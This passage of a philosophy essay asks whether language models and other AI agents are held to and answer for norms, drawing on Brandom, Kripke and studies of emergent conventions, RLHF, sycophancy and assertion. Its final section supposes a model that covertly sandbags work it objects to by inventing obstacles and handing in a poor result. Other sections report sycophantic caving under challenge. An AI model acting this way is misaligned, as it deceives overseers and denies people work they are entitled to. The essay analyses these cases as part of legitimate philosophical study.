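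The receivers provide a real case of Kripke's problem. Wu and Xiao tested them on three contexts that were not used in training. The senders' tokens still matched their states, but the receivers' actions were close to guesses, because each context had its own input, and the inputs for these three had never been active during training. The receivers had learned to give answers that fit the addition rule for six contexts, but nothing they had learned extended the rule to the others.

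Wu and Xiao's main finding is that senders responded to errors in transmission. Each sender received an echo of its last message, and noise sometimes replaced the token in it. When the researchers forced the echo to differ from what the sender had tried to send, the sender became about 23 percentage points more likely to speak at the next step, and its new message helped its partner. Agents trained with echoes from a different episode didn't respond in this way. The behaviour resembles a homesigner repeating a gesture when her mother looks blank, except that the echo is evidence only about the message, not about whether the partner has understood it.

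These agents do very little scorekeeping by Brandom's standard. B does combine A's token with other information, since the same token calls for a different action at each step. But B never uses a token as a reason for sending another, and it doesn't need to track whether A is entitled to its message, because A has always seen its own state.

An experiment could create that need. Suppose A sometimes has to guess its state, and a third agent, C, hears about A only through B. C might learn to rely on B's message only when A had looked, and to stop relying on it if A retracted its own message. C would then be treating B's right to the message as dependent on A's, much as Sam's right to say that the penny is copper depended on Ruth's. A critic could still object that C was tracking how reliable the message was, not whether anyone had a *right* to send it. Answering that objection would require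 giving the agents some way to challenge one another and respond to challenges.

### Language models that settle on a convention

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 language-model agents play a naming game. Agents met in random pairs, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. An agent had a record of only its own last five games, and its prompt didn't mention a larger group. With three of the four models, the whole group was using one letter by about round 15. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

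Nobody chose the letter in advance, but when the whole alphabet was available, groups always settled on A, which individual agents already preferred, probably because of their training text. Interaction also had its own effect, since groups with only two letters to choose from tended to favour one of them even when individual agents began with no preference.

An agent that chose an unusual letter lost points, but the others had no way to object. When Ashery and colleagues added enough agents that always used a different letter, the rest of the group switched to it. The agents had a convention, but in the game, breaking it was no different from failing to coordinate.

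Agents can agree about what others do without agreeing about what anyone *should* do. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) measured these two kinds of agreement separately in populations of 12 language-model agents. In each of 20 rounds, each agent received 10 points and decided how many to put into a pot it shared with three others. The pot grew by 60% and the four agents split it equally. Each point an agent put in therefore produced 1.6 points for the group but returned only 0.4 to that agent.

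After each round, the researchers asked every agent privately what contribution was typical and what contribution was socially acceptable. The agents came to agree on both, but more closely on what was typical. Their views about what was acceptable also helped predict what they did. If an agent had put in 4 points but said 8 was acceptable, it tended to put in about 0.8 more in the next round, other things being equal. However, asking these questions may have helped create the norm, because the researchers included the answers in the agents' later prompts, and asking the questions increased contributions in all four models.

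The agents also rated one another, and those with poor ratings had less influence over who joined their groups. This had little effect on how much low contributors gave in the next round, but discussion had a much larger effect. This suggests the agents responded to what others said as well as to penalties, although the discussions increasingly consisted of agreement.

The agents that Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024) describe in *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* came closer to giving reasons. Ten agents running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played characters in a café for two simulated days. Three of them began with norms they wanted others to adopt, including bans on smoking indoors and on being noisy in public. When a character called Carlos lit a cigarette, another told him about the harm it did, and he apologised and put it out. Twelve minutes later he was smoking again,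 and one of the three told him that smoking was strictly prohibited. The next day Carlos reminded someone else of the rule. In all five runs, all ten agents adopted both bans and kept to them.

The researchers had built much of this process into the program. It has an agent check whether the behaviour it observes conflicts with its norms, extracts norms from conversations, and rejects a new norm if it conflicts with one the agent already has. Rejecting conflicting norms is a small part of scorekeeping, since it involves detecting incompatible commitments. But no step checks whether the character who announced the rule had the authority to announce it.

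Ren and colleagues also accept that language models may already contain human norms. A norm about maintaining a healthy environment appeared in their simulation though no one had added it, but it could easily have come from the training text. Carlos's apology is therefore weak evidence that machines could start a practice of their own, because the models learned from text in which people apologise in much the same way.

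The same problem affects studies of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *MoltNet* (2026) used a language model to look for norms in 189 of its communities and found at least one norm in 130 of them. When automated posts about creating digital tokens spread through the network, agents complained in 30 of the 60 communities that discussed these posts without being flooded by them. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that agents were more likely to object to potentially risky instructions from other agents. But *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues that found the agents' socialisation was often shallow compared with that of human communities. The agents' models had also learned from human text, which includes many complaints about other people's posts.

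Machines could still have a practical reason to develop more of the abilities involved in scorekeeping for themselves. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) describes competitive games in which agents can report one another for breaking norms written into their prompts. In the simplest version, an agent gets no further reward once another agent reports it. An agent could then gain by reporting an innocent rival, so the others would do better if they could tell whether an accuser had grounds. As in Pettit's genealogy, their dealings with one another would create a need for an ability they didn't yet have.

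### Taking conversation inward

*The SocialAI School* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2023) uses counting to illustrate Vygotsky's idea that children internalize conversation. A child first counts aloud with an adult's guidance, and later silently without it.

Colas and colleagues propose building machines that develop in this way. An agent would explore a world while a partner described what it was doing, gave it advice and suggested plans. The agent would learn to use this language and then to produce it itself, to guide its own behaviour when the partner was absent.

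Some programs already do part of this. An agent that has learned to describe its actions as its partner would can learn from failed attempts. If it tries to pick up a red ball and picks up a green one, it can treat the attempt as a successful example of picking up a green ball. A program called IMAGINE also invents new goals by recombining descriptions of old ones. For example, an agent that had heard about feeding a plant and stroking a cat might try to feed the cat, and could discover that its way of feeding plants doesn't work for cats.

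These agents internalise a partner's descriptions of what they do, but the partner never contradicts them. On Pettit's account, contradiction is what gives a speaker a reason to look for evidence. Colas and colleagues want future agents to internalise corrections and explanations too, and to test what they learn from others, because a culture can mislead its members. For example, support for an Earth-centred astronomy delayed acceptance of the Sun-centred theory.

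Colas and colleagues say that machines couldn't learn human norms and values in social isolation. That is true, just as nobody could learn Portuguese in isolation, but it doesn't show that a solitary learner couldn't question its own beliefs. Kovač and colleagues distinguish entering an existing culture from creating one, and the agents that Colas and colleagues have in mind would enter ours.

To test whether a machine can learn something from a partner's objections that it couldn't learn alone, researchers could train one group of agents with a partner that sometimes disagreed with them, and another group with instruments that provided the same information. They could then give both groups the test with the misleading window. If only the agents with a partner passed, they would have learned something from disagreement that the others hadn't learned from the instruments. If both groups passed,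 the partner would have been one useful source of correction among others.

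## Deployed language models: are they held to norms, and do they answer to them?

Unlike a person who has always lived alone, the language models that companies offer to the public have had a lot of contact with people. They learned from an enormous amount of human writing, people then rated their answers, and users now question them and complain about their mistakes. It's less clear whether this is the kind of contact that thinking requires, if it requires any.

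Suppose a user asks a model whether a magnet will pick up a British penny dated 2005, and the model says no, because pennies are copper. The user points out that pennies of that date are plated steel, and the model apologises and takes its answer back. Ruth ought to do much the same when Joan holds a magnet over her penny. Brandom would say that Ruth had undertaken a commitment and lost her entitlement to it, but philosophers disagree about whether the model undertook one.

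### How training on human feedback works

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. At that stage it might continue a question with an answer, a second question or an insult, depending on what tends to follow such text. Companies then train it to answer as they want. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, describe the usual way of doing this with human judgments:

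1. People compare several answers to the same prompt and rank them.
2. Engineers train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people preferred.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

For each pair of answers, the reward model's error is −ln σ(*a* − *b*), where *a* is its score for the answer people preferred and *b* is its score for the other one. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) turns the difference into a probability. Suppose people preferred an answer that mentioned steel pennies to the copper answer. If the reward model scores the steel answer 2 points higher, σ(2) is about 0.88 and the error is 0.13. If it scores the steel answer 2 points lower, the error is 2.13.

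The last stage also includes a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. Without it, the model could start producing strange text that the reward model happens to score highly. Some companies leave out the reward model and train directly on the comparisons, and some have language models do part of the rating.

### A norm or just a reward?

A rater who marks down the copper answer because it is false applies a norm. But the model doesn't receive the rater's reason. Training just changes its settings to make such answers rarer. Okrent's objection to Brandom applies here, since correction that only makes behaviour rarer doesn't create a norm that the trained creature could break.

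A model trained on feedback can still make mistakes, because the raters' standard can differ from the reward. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people, and reward models trained on their choices, sometimes preferred a convincing answer that agreed with the user over a correct one. A model that has learned to flatter earns a high reward while failing a standard that most raters would endorse if asked. That standard is a norm the model can break, but it may belong only to the people, just as only Dreamer's designers wanted diamonds.

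Arai and Tsugawa think it belongs to the exchange between people and models. They treat a bad rating as a sanction in Brandom's sense, and argue that human preferences, together with the reward model trained on them, ground the correctness of a model's answers. They call this a consensus theory of truth. Part of their case is that a text-only model has contact with the world only through people. They say that if someone replaced every "Apples are red" in its training text with "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably come to believe that.

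Perhaps it would, but apples would still be red. If the raters had read the same altered text, a consensus theory would have trouble explaining what was wrong with the model's answer. The village that took a cow for a horse raised the same problem. Brandom tries to avoid it by letting a single speaker score everyone else as wrong, so Arai and Tsugawa are defending a claim he was careful not to make. Their premise also doesn't cover models that learn from images, or from problems where running a program shows whether the answer was right.

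Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, gives a different reason why feedback falls short. People who correct a child treat her as committed to something she must justify or retract. According to Sambrotta, engineers only calibrate a model, which learns which words tend to follow which.

This underestimates what a model can learn from ratings. Raters often reject an answer because its conclusion doesn't follow, so training can teach a model something about what follows from what, even though it receives only a number. Sambrotta is right that no rater waits for the model to defend itself, but users do. The objection about steel pennies reaches the model in words, and the model can concede, ask for a source or disagree. That conversation is much more like Tom's complaint to Maya than the ratings are.

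### Patterns that norms leave behind

In *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* (2024), Gubelmann discusses the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols that a system connects only with other symbols could be about anything. He argues that this is a problem only if we think of the system as a mind that manipulates inner symbols, or accept a questionable theory of meaning. This claim is more limited than what the title might suggest, which is that training makes models part of a norm-governed practice.

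Gubelmann holds that norms govern how people use the word "copper", and that people who follow those norms leave patterns in what they write. A model can pick up these patterns, so he sees no limit in principle to how well it could perform a linguistic task. But in his slides for a talk on the subject, he adds that, on a view like Brandom's, this doesn't mean the model understands meaning. The model is like Kusch's tourists, who stand on the right of the escalator without knowing that there is a rule.

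Gubelmann's other 2024 paper, *Large Language Models, Agency, and Why Speech Acts are Beyond Them (For Now)*, is consistent with this. He argues that using language is acting, that acting requires intentions, and that only autonomous organisms have intentions. He thinks language models are mechanisms that depend on others, although they have taken a first step towards autonomy. So in both papers, models benefit from a norm-governed practice without being full members of it.

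A hare hunter that had lived its whole life alone could meet the second paper's requirement, so the requirement isn't social. Models don't meet it, even with millions of users. If Gubelmann is right, this is because they aren't organisms, and more interaction with people wouldn't help them meet it.

### Taking responsibility for a claim

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, use Brandom's theory to argue that machines can't assert anything:

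1. To assert something is to act, and to take responsibility for what one has said.
2. Machines can't be responsible for what they do.
3. So machines can't make assertions.

They conclude that a machine's output is a reason to believe something only if a person vouches for that output. A doctor who passes on a machine's diagnosis, for example, remains responsible for it and can't avoid that responsibility by citing the machine. They compare the output to the squawk of Brandom's parrot. If the squawk is reliable, people can infer from it that something red is nearby, even though the parrot hasn't told them so.

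Part of their case concerns action. Brandom describes a two-year-old who walks in and announces that the house is on fire, but has no idea that this is a reason to grab a favourite toy and run. Sparrow and Flenady similarly argue that ChatGPT could report that red things are coloured but couldn't stop at a red light. This argument is less convincing now that language models also operate other software. A model might report that a folder holds the only copy of a file, and then act consistently with that report by backing up the file before deleting the folder.

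The remaining issue is responsibility. Sparrow and Flenady think that holding something responsible makes sense only if we can imagine it feeling remorse or suffering punishment, and that we can't make sense of either in a machine without an expressive face and body. They ask what it would mean to say that something that looked like a filing cabinet felt remorse. Their argument requires only the common view that machines aren't moral agents, not this explanation for it.

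But the common view isn't enough for the argument, which also has to show that whatever prevents us from blaming a machine for harm prevents the machine from owing a reason for a claim. People seem able to have one kind of responsibility without the other. We wouldn't hold a six-year-old responsible for a car accident, but when she says it's raining, we can ask how she knows and expect her to take it back if she was looking at a lawn sprinkler. Brandom also denied in 2018 that having concepts depends on being able to feel, so he can accept that assertion requires responsibility without accepting that responsibility requires being able to suffer.

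### Respect between speakers

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, starts from the idea that conversation is a joint project. He says you have *discursive respect* for someone if you are disposed to give proper weight to what they want from the conversation, and to act accordingly. He argues:

1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of it.
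3. So they can't be cooperative speakers.
4. To make an assertion, one must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that fully successful human assertions do.
5. Only something that can be a cooperative speaker is able to do that.
6. So present-day language models can't make assertions.

Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller ask why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it, but not when a computer plays the same words over the same loudspeaker. Almotahari replies that passengers may learn something from both, just as they can learn the time from a clock, but only the employee can give them her word.

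Almotahari defends the second premise by considering what users owe a model. He argues that if you have discursive respect for me and I don't return it, I am taking advantage of you. So if a model had discursive respect for its users, they would owe it the same. But while you owe a person an explanation or an apology if you walk away when they are in the middle of a sentence, you owe a model nothing if you close the browser tab while it is still writing. Almotahari infers that models have no discursive respect for us. He suggests that the difference may be that disrespect can make a person "feel small", and he would accept that a model vulnerable in that way could be a cooperative speaker.

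The fact that we may close the tab doesn't seem to show that the model lacked the disposition Almotahari defined. A volunteer on a telephone helpline might tell callers to hang up whenever they have what they need. She pays close attention to what each caller wants, but a caller who hangs up in the middle of her sentence doesn't wrong her, because her only aim was to give the caller what they needed. Almotahari could answer that the volunteer has waived a claim that a model never had. But then models fail because they can't be wronged, and he would have to explain why only something that can be wronged can tell you what a penny is made of.

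### Does a model mean anything by "bat"?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a language model's words have no meaning. They say that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models can't have such intentions.

For the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window and mistakes it for the flying mammal. She says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it's a piece of sports equipment and naturally takes her to mean that. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge her statement false. If so, the meaning of "bat" depended on what she intended and not just on how others understood her.

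Sita doesn't need to think about her intention, as long as a thought involving the concept of the animal explains why she used the word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for denying that models have anything similar. A model gives the letters of "bat" the same numerical code whichever kind of bat is meant. It is trained only to predict pieces of text, and fine-tuning, even with human feedback, works in much the same way.

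The point about codes applies only to the model's input. Each layer of the network then adjusts the code according to the words around it. Arai and Tsugawa illustrate this with "That pig is grunting, so it must be happy", where part of one model strongly connects "it" with "that" and "pig". A model given text about something squeaking and flapping is therefore in a different internal state from one given text about a cricket match, and this difference can help explain its output. Training on human feedback also involves more than predicting existing text, because it rewards answers the model itself has generated.

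Hattiangadi and Schoubye also point out that a model's internal codes are open to infinitely many interpretations. But Kripke's sceptic would say the same about whatever happens in Sita's head, so this isn't a special problem for machines.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reply that speakers can borrow meanings from a community. Someone who has read only that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic has a false belief, since Gödel proved it, but her belief is still about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model can likewise inherit the histories of meaningful use behind the words in its training text. Their argument is one answer to the question that the Swampman case left open.

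Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name's reference requires an intention to borrow it. In Kripke's example, someone hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark, so that person's "Napoleon" doesn't refer to the emperor. The example is a good reason to require something of the borrower, but the requirement may be small. A model that keeps using "Peano" for the man its texts describe hasn't given the name to something else, as the aardvark's owner did.

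Even if their argument succeeds, it gives little support to the social view. Sita needs a community to have English words, but on their account, her concepts and the role those concepts play in producing what she says are facts about her. Someone who had always lived alone might also have concepts that play this role.

### Is standing something only people can give?

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, describes three features of any exchange between a person and a language model:

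- Only the person enforces standards of correctness.
- Only people are accountable for what follows.
- The output has standing only if people take it up.

Fenoglio thinks this would remain true however capable models became, because taking part in a practice means occupying a position in it, and no behaviour could show that a model occupies one. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give models such a position.

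The requirement of uptake doesn't distinguish models from people, since a letter that nobody opens has no standing in a conversation, whoever wrote it. The claim about correctness is doubtful too. If a model writes a program that divides by zero, the program fails whether or not anyone is watching, and the model may correct it before a person sees it. Fenoglio could say that the failure matters only because people want working programs. That may be true, but it is still the model that makes the correction.

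Fenoglio also disagrees with Hattiangadi and Schoubye about why models fall short. He thinks a model's words get their meaning from how people take them up, whereas for Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Sita's hearers couldn't settle what she meant. Both arguments imply that models aren't full participants, but at most one can be right about where meaning comes from.

If future institutions admitted models, a model could gain standing on the day the rules changed without changing internally. That makes sense for standing in a court or a club, but it is much harder to believe that the model's states would begin to be about pennies on that day. Montminy raised the same difficulty about Crusoe's first meeting with Friday.

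### In the game without playing it

The philosopher Peter Wolfendale takes the middle position that language models are in the game of giving and asking for reasons without strictly playing it. The penny conversation shows how this could be true. The user can challenge the model's claim, repeat it to a friend, or point out that it conflicts with something the model wrote earlier. The claim therefore affects the score that people keep, whether or not the model keeps one. This is close to Brandom's description of computers as second-class members of the human community.

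It leaves open what a model would have to do to become a player. Users already attribute commitments to models when they complain that an answer contradicts an earlier one, and a model that withdraws its claim about pennies at least appears to acknowledge a commitment. Brandom also requires mutual recognition, which is harder to find. People often accept a model's corrections, but few would think they owed the model an explanation for ignoring them.

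Dorsch (2025) applies the idea of mindshaping to a robot. In McGeer's version of that idea, parents treat infants as meaning more than they do, which helps the infants grow into speakers. This suggests that if people treated a robot as answerable, and it learned to regulate itself by their complaints, their treatment would have helped to make it answerable. Critics who demand full agency before anyone may complain about a robot's conduct would exclude infants too. But the robot would have to use the complaints to govern what it did. Being shaped is not enough to make it answerable, since Zawidzki's definition of mindshaping covers even baby rats.

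### What does an assertion commit a speaker to?

G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that the speaker presents herself as believing that it's raining by asserting it, and then denies that she believes it. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used such sentences to test whether 12 language models take account of what an assertion involves.

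They selected 200 simple statements from candidates generated by a language model and gave each one three endings. For example, a character called Robin says the side gate is closed, then adds "but that's okay", "but I don't believe that" or "but it isn't". Like people, the models generally accepted the first ending most often, the second (Moore's kind of sentence) less often, and the third least often.

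The models could have learned just that such sentences sound odd. So Zheng and colleagues changed the situation and kept the words. A teacher now asks Robin to read aloud the sentence on her worksheet, "The side gate is closed", and add a comment of her own. Robin isn't vouching for the sentence, so she can sensibly add that she doesn't believe it. The table shows how much more often models accepted what she said when she was reading aloud, in percentage points:

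| What Robin says | With step-by-step reasoning | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't believe the sentence she has read out | +53 | +40 |
| The sentence she has read out is true, "but that's okay" | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 | +10 |

The last row is a control. "It's my turn" isn't on the worksheet, so Robin is asserting it, and reading aloud shouldn't excuse her. Most of the models distinguished an assertion from a recital of the same words, which counts against the idea that models only track which words go together.

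The models did worse on a second set of questions. Zheng and colleagues asked them how likely Robin was to say various things in 12 situations, and then which situation she was probably in, given what she had said. The answers should be consistent with each other. In one situation, Robin has good evidence for something but can't bring herself to believe it, like someone who has seen the safety inspection of a glass skywalk but still expects it to give way. Most models answered that she wouldn't say "It is safe, but I don't believe it is" in that situation. But when given that sentence, many of them answered that she might be in that situation.

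Without step-by-step reasoning, models made this kind of mismatch in 2% to 34% of the situations where they had ruled the sentence out, depending on the model family. With step-by-step reasoning, they did so in 27% to 58%. In two of the families, more than 89% of the written reasoning in the earlier tests mentioned Moore by name. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers.

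This gives some support to Sambrotta, who thinks models conform to the patterns of assertion without grasping its norms. But people asked about 12 situations in both directions might also give answers that don't fit together. The questions were also all about Robin, so they test whether a model can keep score on someone else, which is only part of what Brandom requires. They don't test whether it takes on commitments of its own.

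### Obligations, permissions and rules

Keeping score also requires knowing what follows from a norm. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on inferences about what people must and may do. GPT-4o did best, getting 84% of the simpler problems right with no examples and 97% with an example of each pattern.

Surprisingly, most of the models often rejected the inference from "you must" to "you may" (if you must answer a question, you are allowed to answer it). But they tended to accept the equivalent inference that if you aren't allowed to do something, you don't have to do it. Some of the errors are debatable. Given that people must look after their health, GPT-4o refused to infer that they "can choose to". The researchers meant this phrase as a permission, but it normally suggests that you can also choose not to, so the refusal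 seems reasonable.

GPT-4o also did better when the content agreed with common sense (94%) than when it didn't (72%). People show the same bias, and nobody thinks it excludes them from the practice of giving reasons. So the benchmark is weak evidence for excluding models, and the five models tested are now old.

Barman and colleagues designed their tests with Kripke's problem in mind. A model that gets many sums right might still be following some variant of quus. They therefore asked ten models to state a general rule and then apply it to new cases. One problem is about a woman who collects 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to write the formula, (*a* − *b* − *c*) × *d*, and then use it for a laboratory that sells ceramic blanks. Two of the models did about equally well when they solved the new problems directly, but not when they had to use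 their own formulas:

| | Solved directly | Solved with its own formula | With its own formula and the most demanding numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 91.6% | 86.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |

The larger model wrote the right formula for 191 of the 214 problems. It got 181 of those 191 right with the original numbers but only 90 with the most demanding numbers, even though it had the right formula in front of it. Kripke thought we say that Jones means plus if his errors look like slips in our own procedure, and many of the model's errors would probably look like that.

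Another test comes closer to the distinction between following a rule and acting in line with it. Barman and colleagues gave the models a rule for adding two numbers digit by digit and told them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right but carried out the rule correctly in only 24 of those 90, so it must have found most of the answers some other way. It often didn't follow the instruction, but that doesn't show that it meant something other than plus. A bookkeeper who does a sum in her head when asked for long addition still knows how to add. The models are also small by current standards, so their failures don't show what language models in general can do.

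Barman and colleagues note that a benchmark records past judgments about a fixed set of cases, whereas an ongoing practice holds a human speaker to a rule. Tests in which someone objects to a model's answer are closer to that practice.

### Keeping a claim under challenge

The model was right to back down when the user mentioned steel pennies, but it should have been more reluctant if the user had only asked, "Are you sure?" Philippe Laban and colleagues tested this second kind of challenge in *Are You Sure?* (2023). Ten language models answered questions from seven classification tasks, and a simulated user then expressed doubt without giving a reason. The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 17%.

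A speaker who knew what entitled her to a claim would have checked it when challenged, and usually kept it. These models seemed to treat a challenge as evidence that they were wrong, perhaps partly because their training had rewarded agreement. This supports the view that they were conditioned to please and weren't answering for what they had said. But training can also reduce the effect, as Laban and colleagues found when they trained one model on suitable examples.

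In 2025, Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues found that language models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3, became more confident in an answer, and less likely to change it, when they could see that they had already given it. But the models gave too much weight to advice from another source that disagreed with their answer, compared with advice that agreed.

So a model can be stubborn about a claim because it made that claim, and also give way too easily when someone disagrees. Neither is a good response to reasons, but the stubbornness is at least a rough form of standing by what one has said, which the parrot doesn't do at all. People are also biased towards their own earlier answers, as Trouche's participants were. These findings therefore bear on how well models answer for their claims, but don't show that they can't. They also don't affect Fenoglio's argument, which rules out behavioural evidence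 in advance.

### Training with reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) describes experiments aimed at stopping older versions of Anthropic's model Claude from misbehaving in a test made up of fictional dilemmas. Training on similar cases improved the model's score on that test but not in separate audits. Training it to advise people about their ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents explaining how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AI systems that behave well, also helped. So training did not work best when the cases resembled the test, although it should have if training only conditions a model.

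This is some evidence against the claim that correction gives a model only habits tied to particular cases. Something the model learned from advising others carried over to its own conduct, although the situations were very different. Pettit's humanoids do something similar when they learn to question one another and then begin to question themselves. But the results don't show that the model saw the reasons *as* reasons. Advice and explanations may just contain patterns that are useful in more situations than the patterns in a list of cases.

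The effect of the direct training didn't extend to the separate audits, so Sambrotta's description of training as calibration fits that training fairly well. Similarly, someone who was honest only at work might be following a rule about work, but we wouldn't say they understood what is wrong with lying.

### Doubts that a model doesn't voice

A model could also respond to a reason without stating it. Suppose a company asks a model to help train other models to evade monitoring. The model's internal states represent an ethical objection to the work, but instead of refusing, it abandons solutions that work, invents obstacles and hands in a poor result.

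If the model refused openly, its users could ask why and dispute the answer. A poor result is harder to interpret, because a model that lacked the ability would produce one too. The users would need a way to find out whether the model's objection had caused the poor result.

If it had, the model would be the reverse of the parrot, whose words have no effect on what else it does. The case would count against the view that ethical considerations can affect only what a model writes about right and wrong, not how it acts. But the model wouldn't be answering for its actions in the way full agency requires. When Maya has doubts about helping Tom move, she can tell him, and he can argue with her or find someone else. The model's users would have no such chance, and they might well believe it was doing its best.

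The case is also a problem for mindshaping. Tom can complain to Maya because he notices that she hasn't turned up. If nobody noticed what the model was doing, nobody could object.
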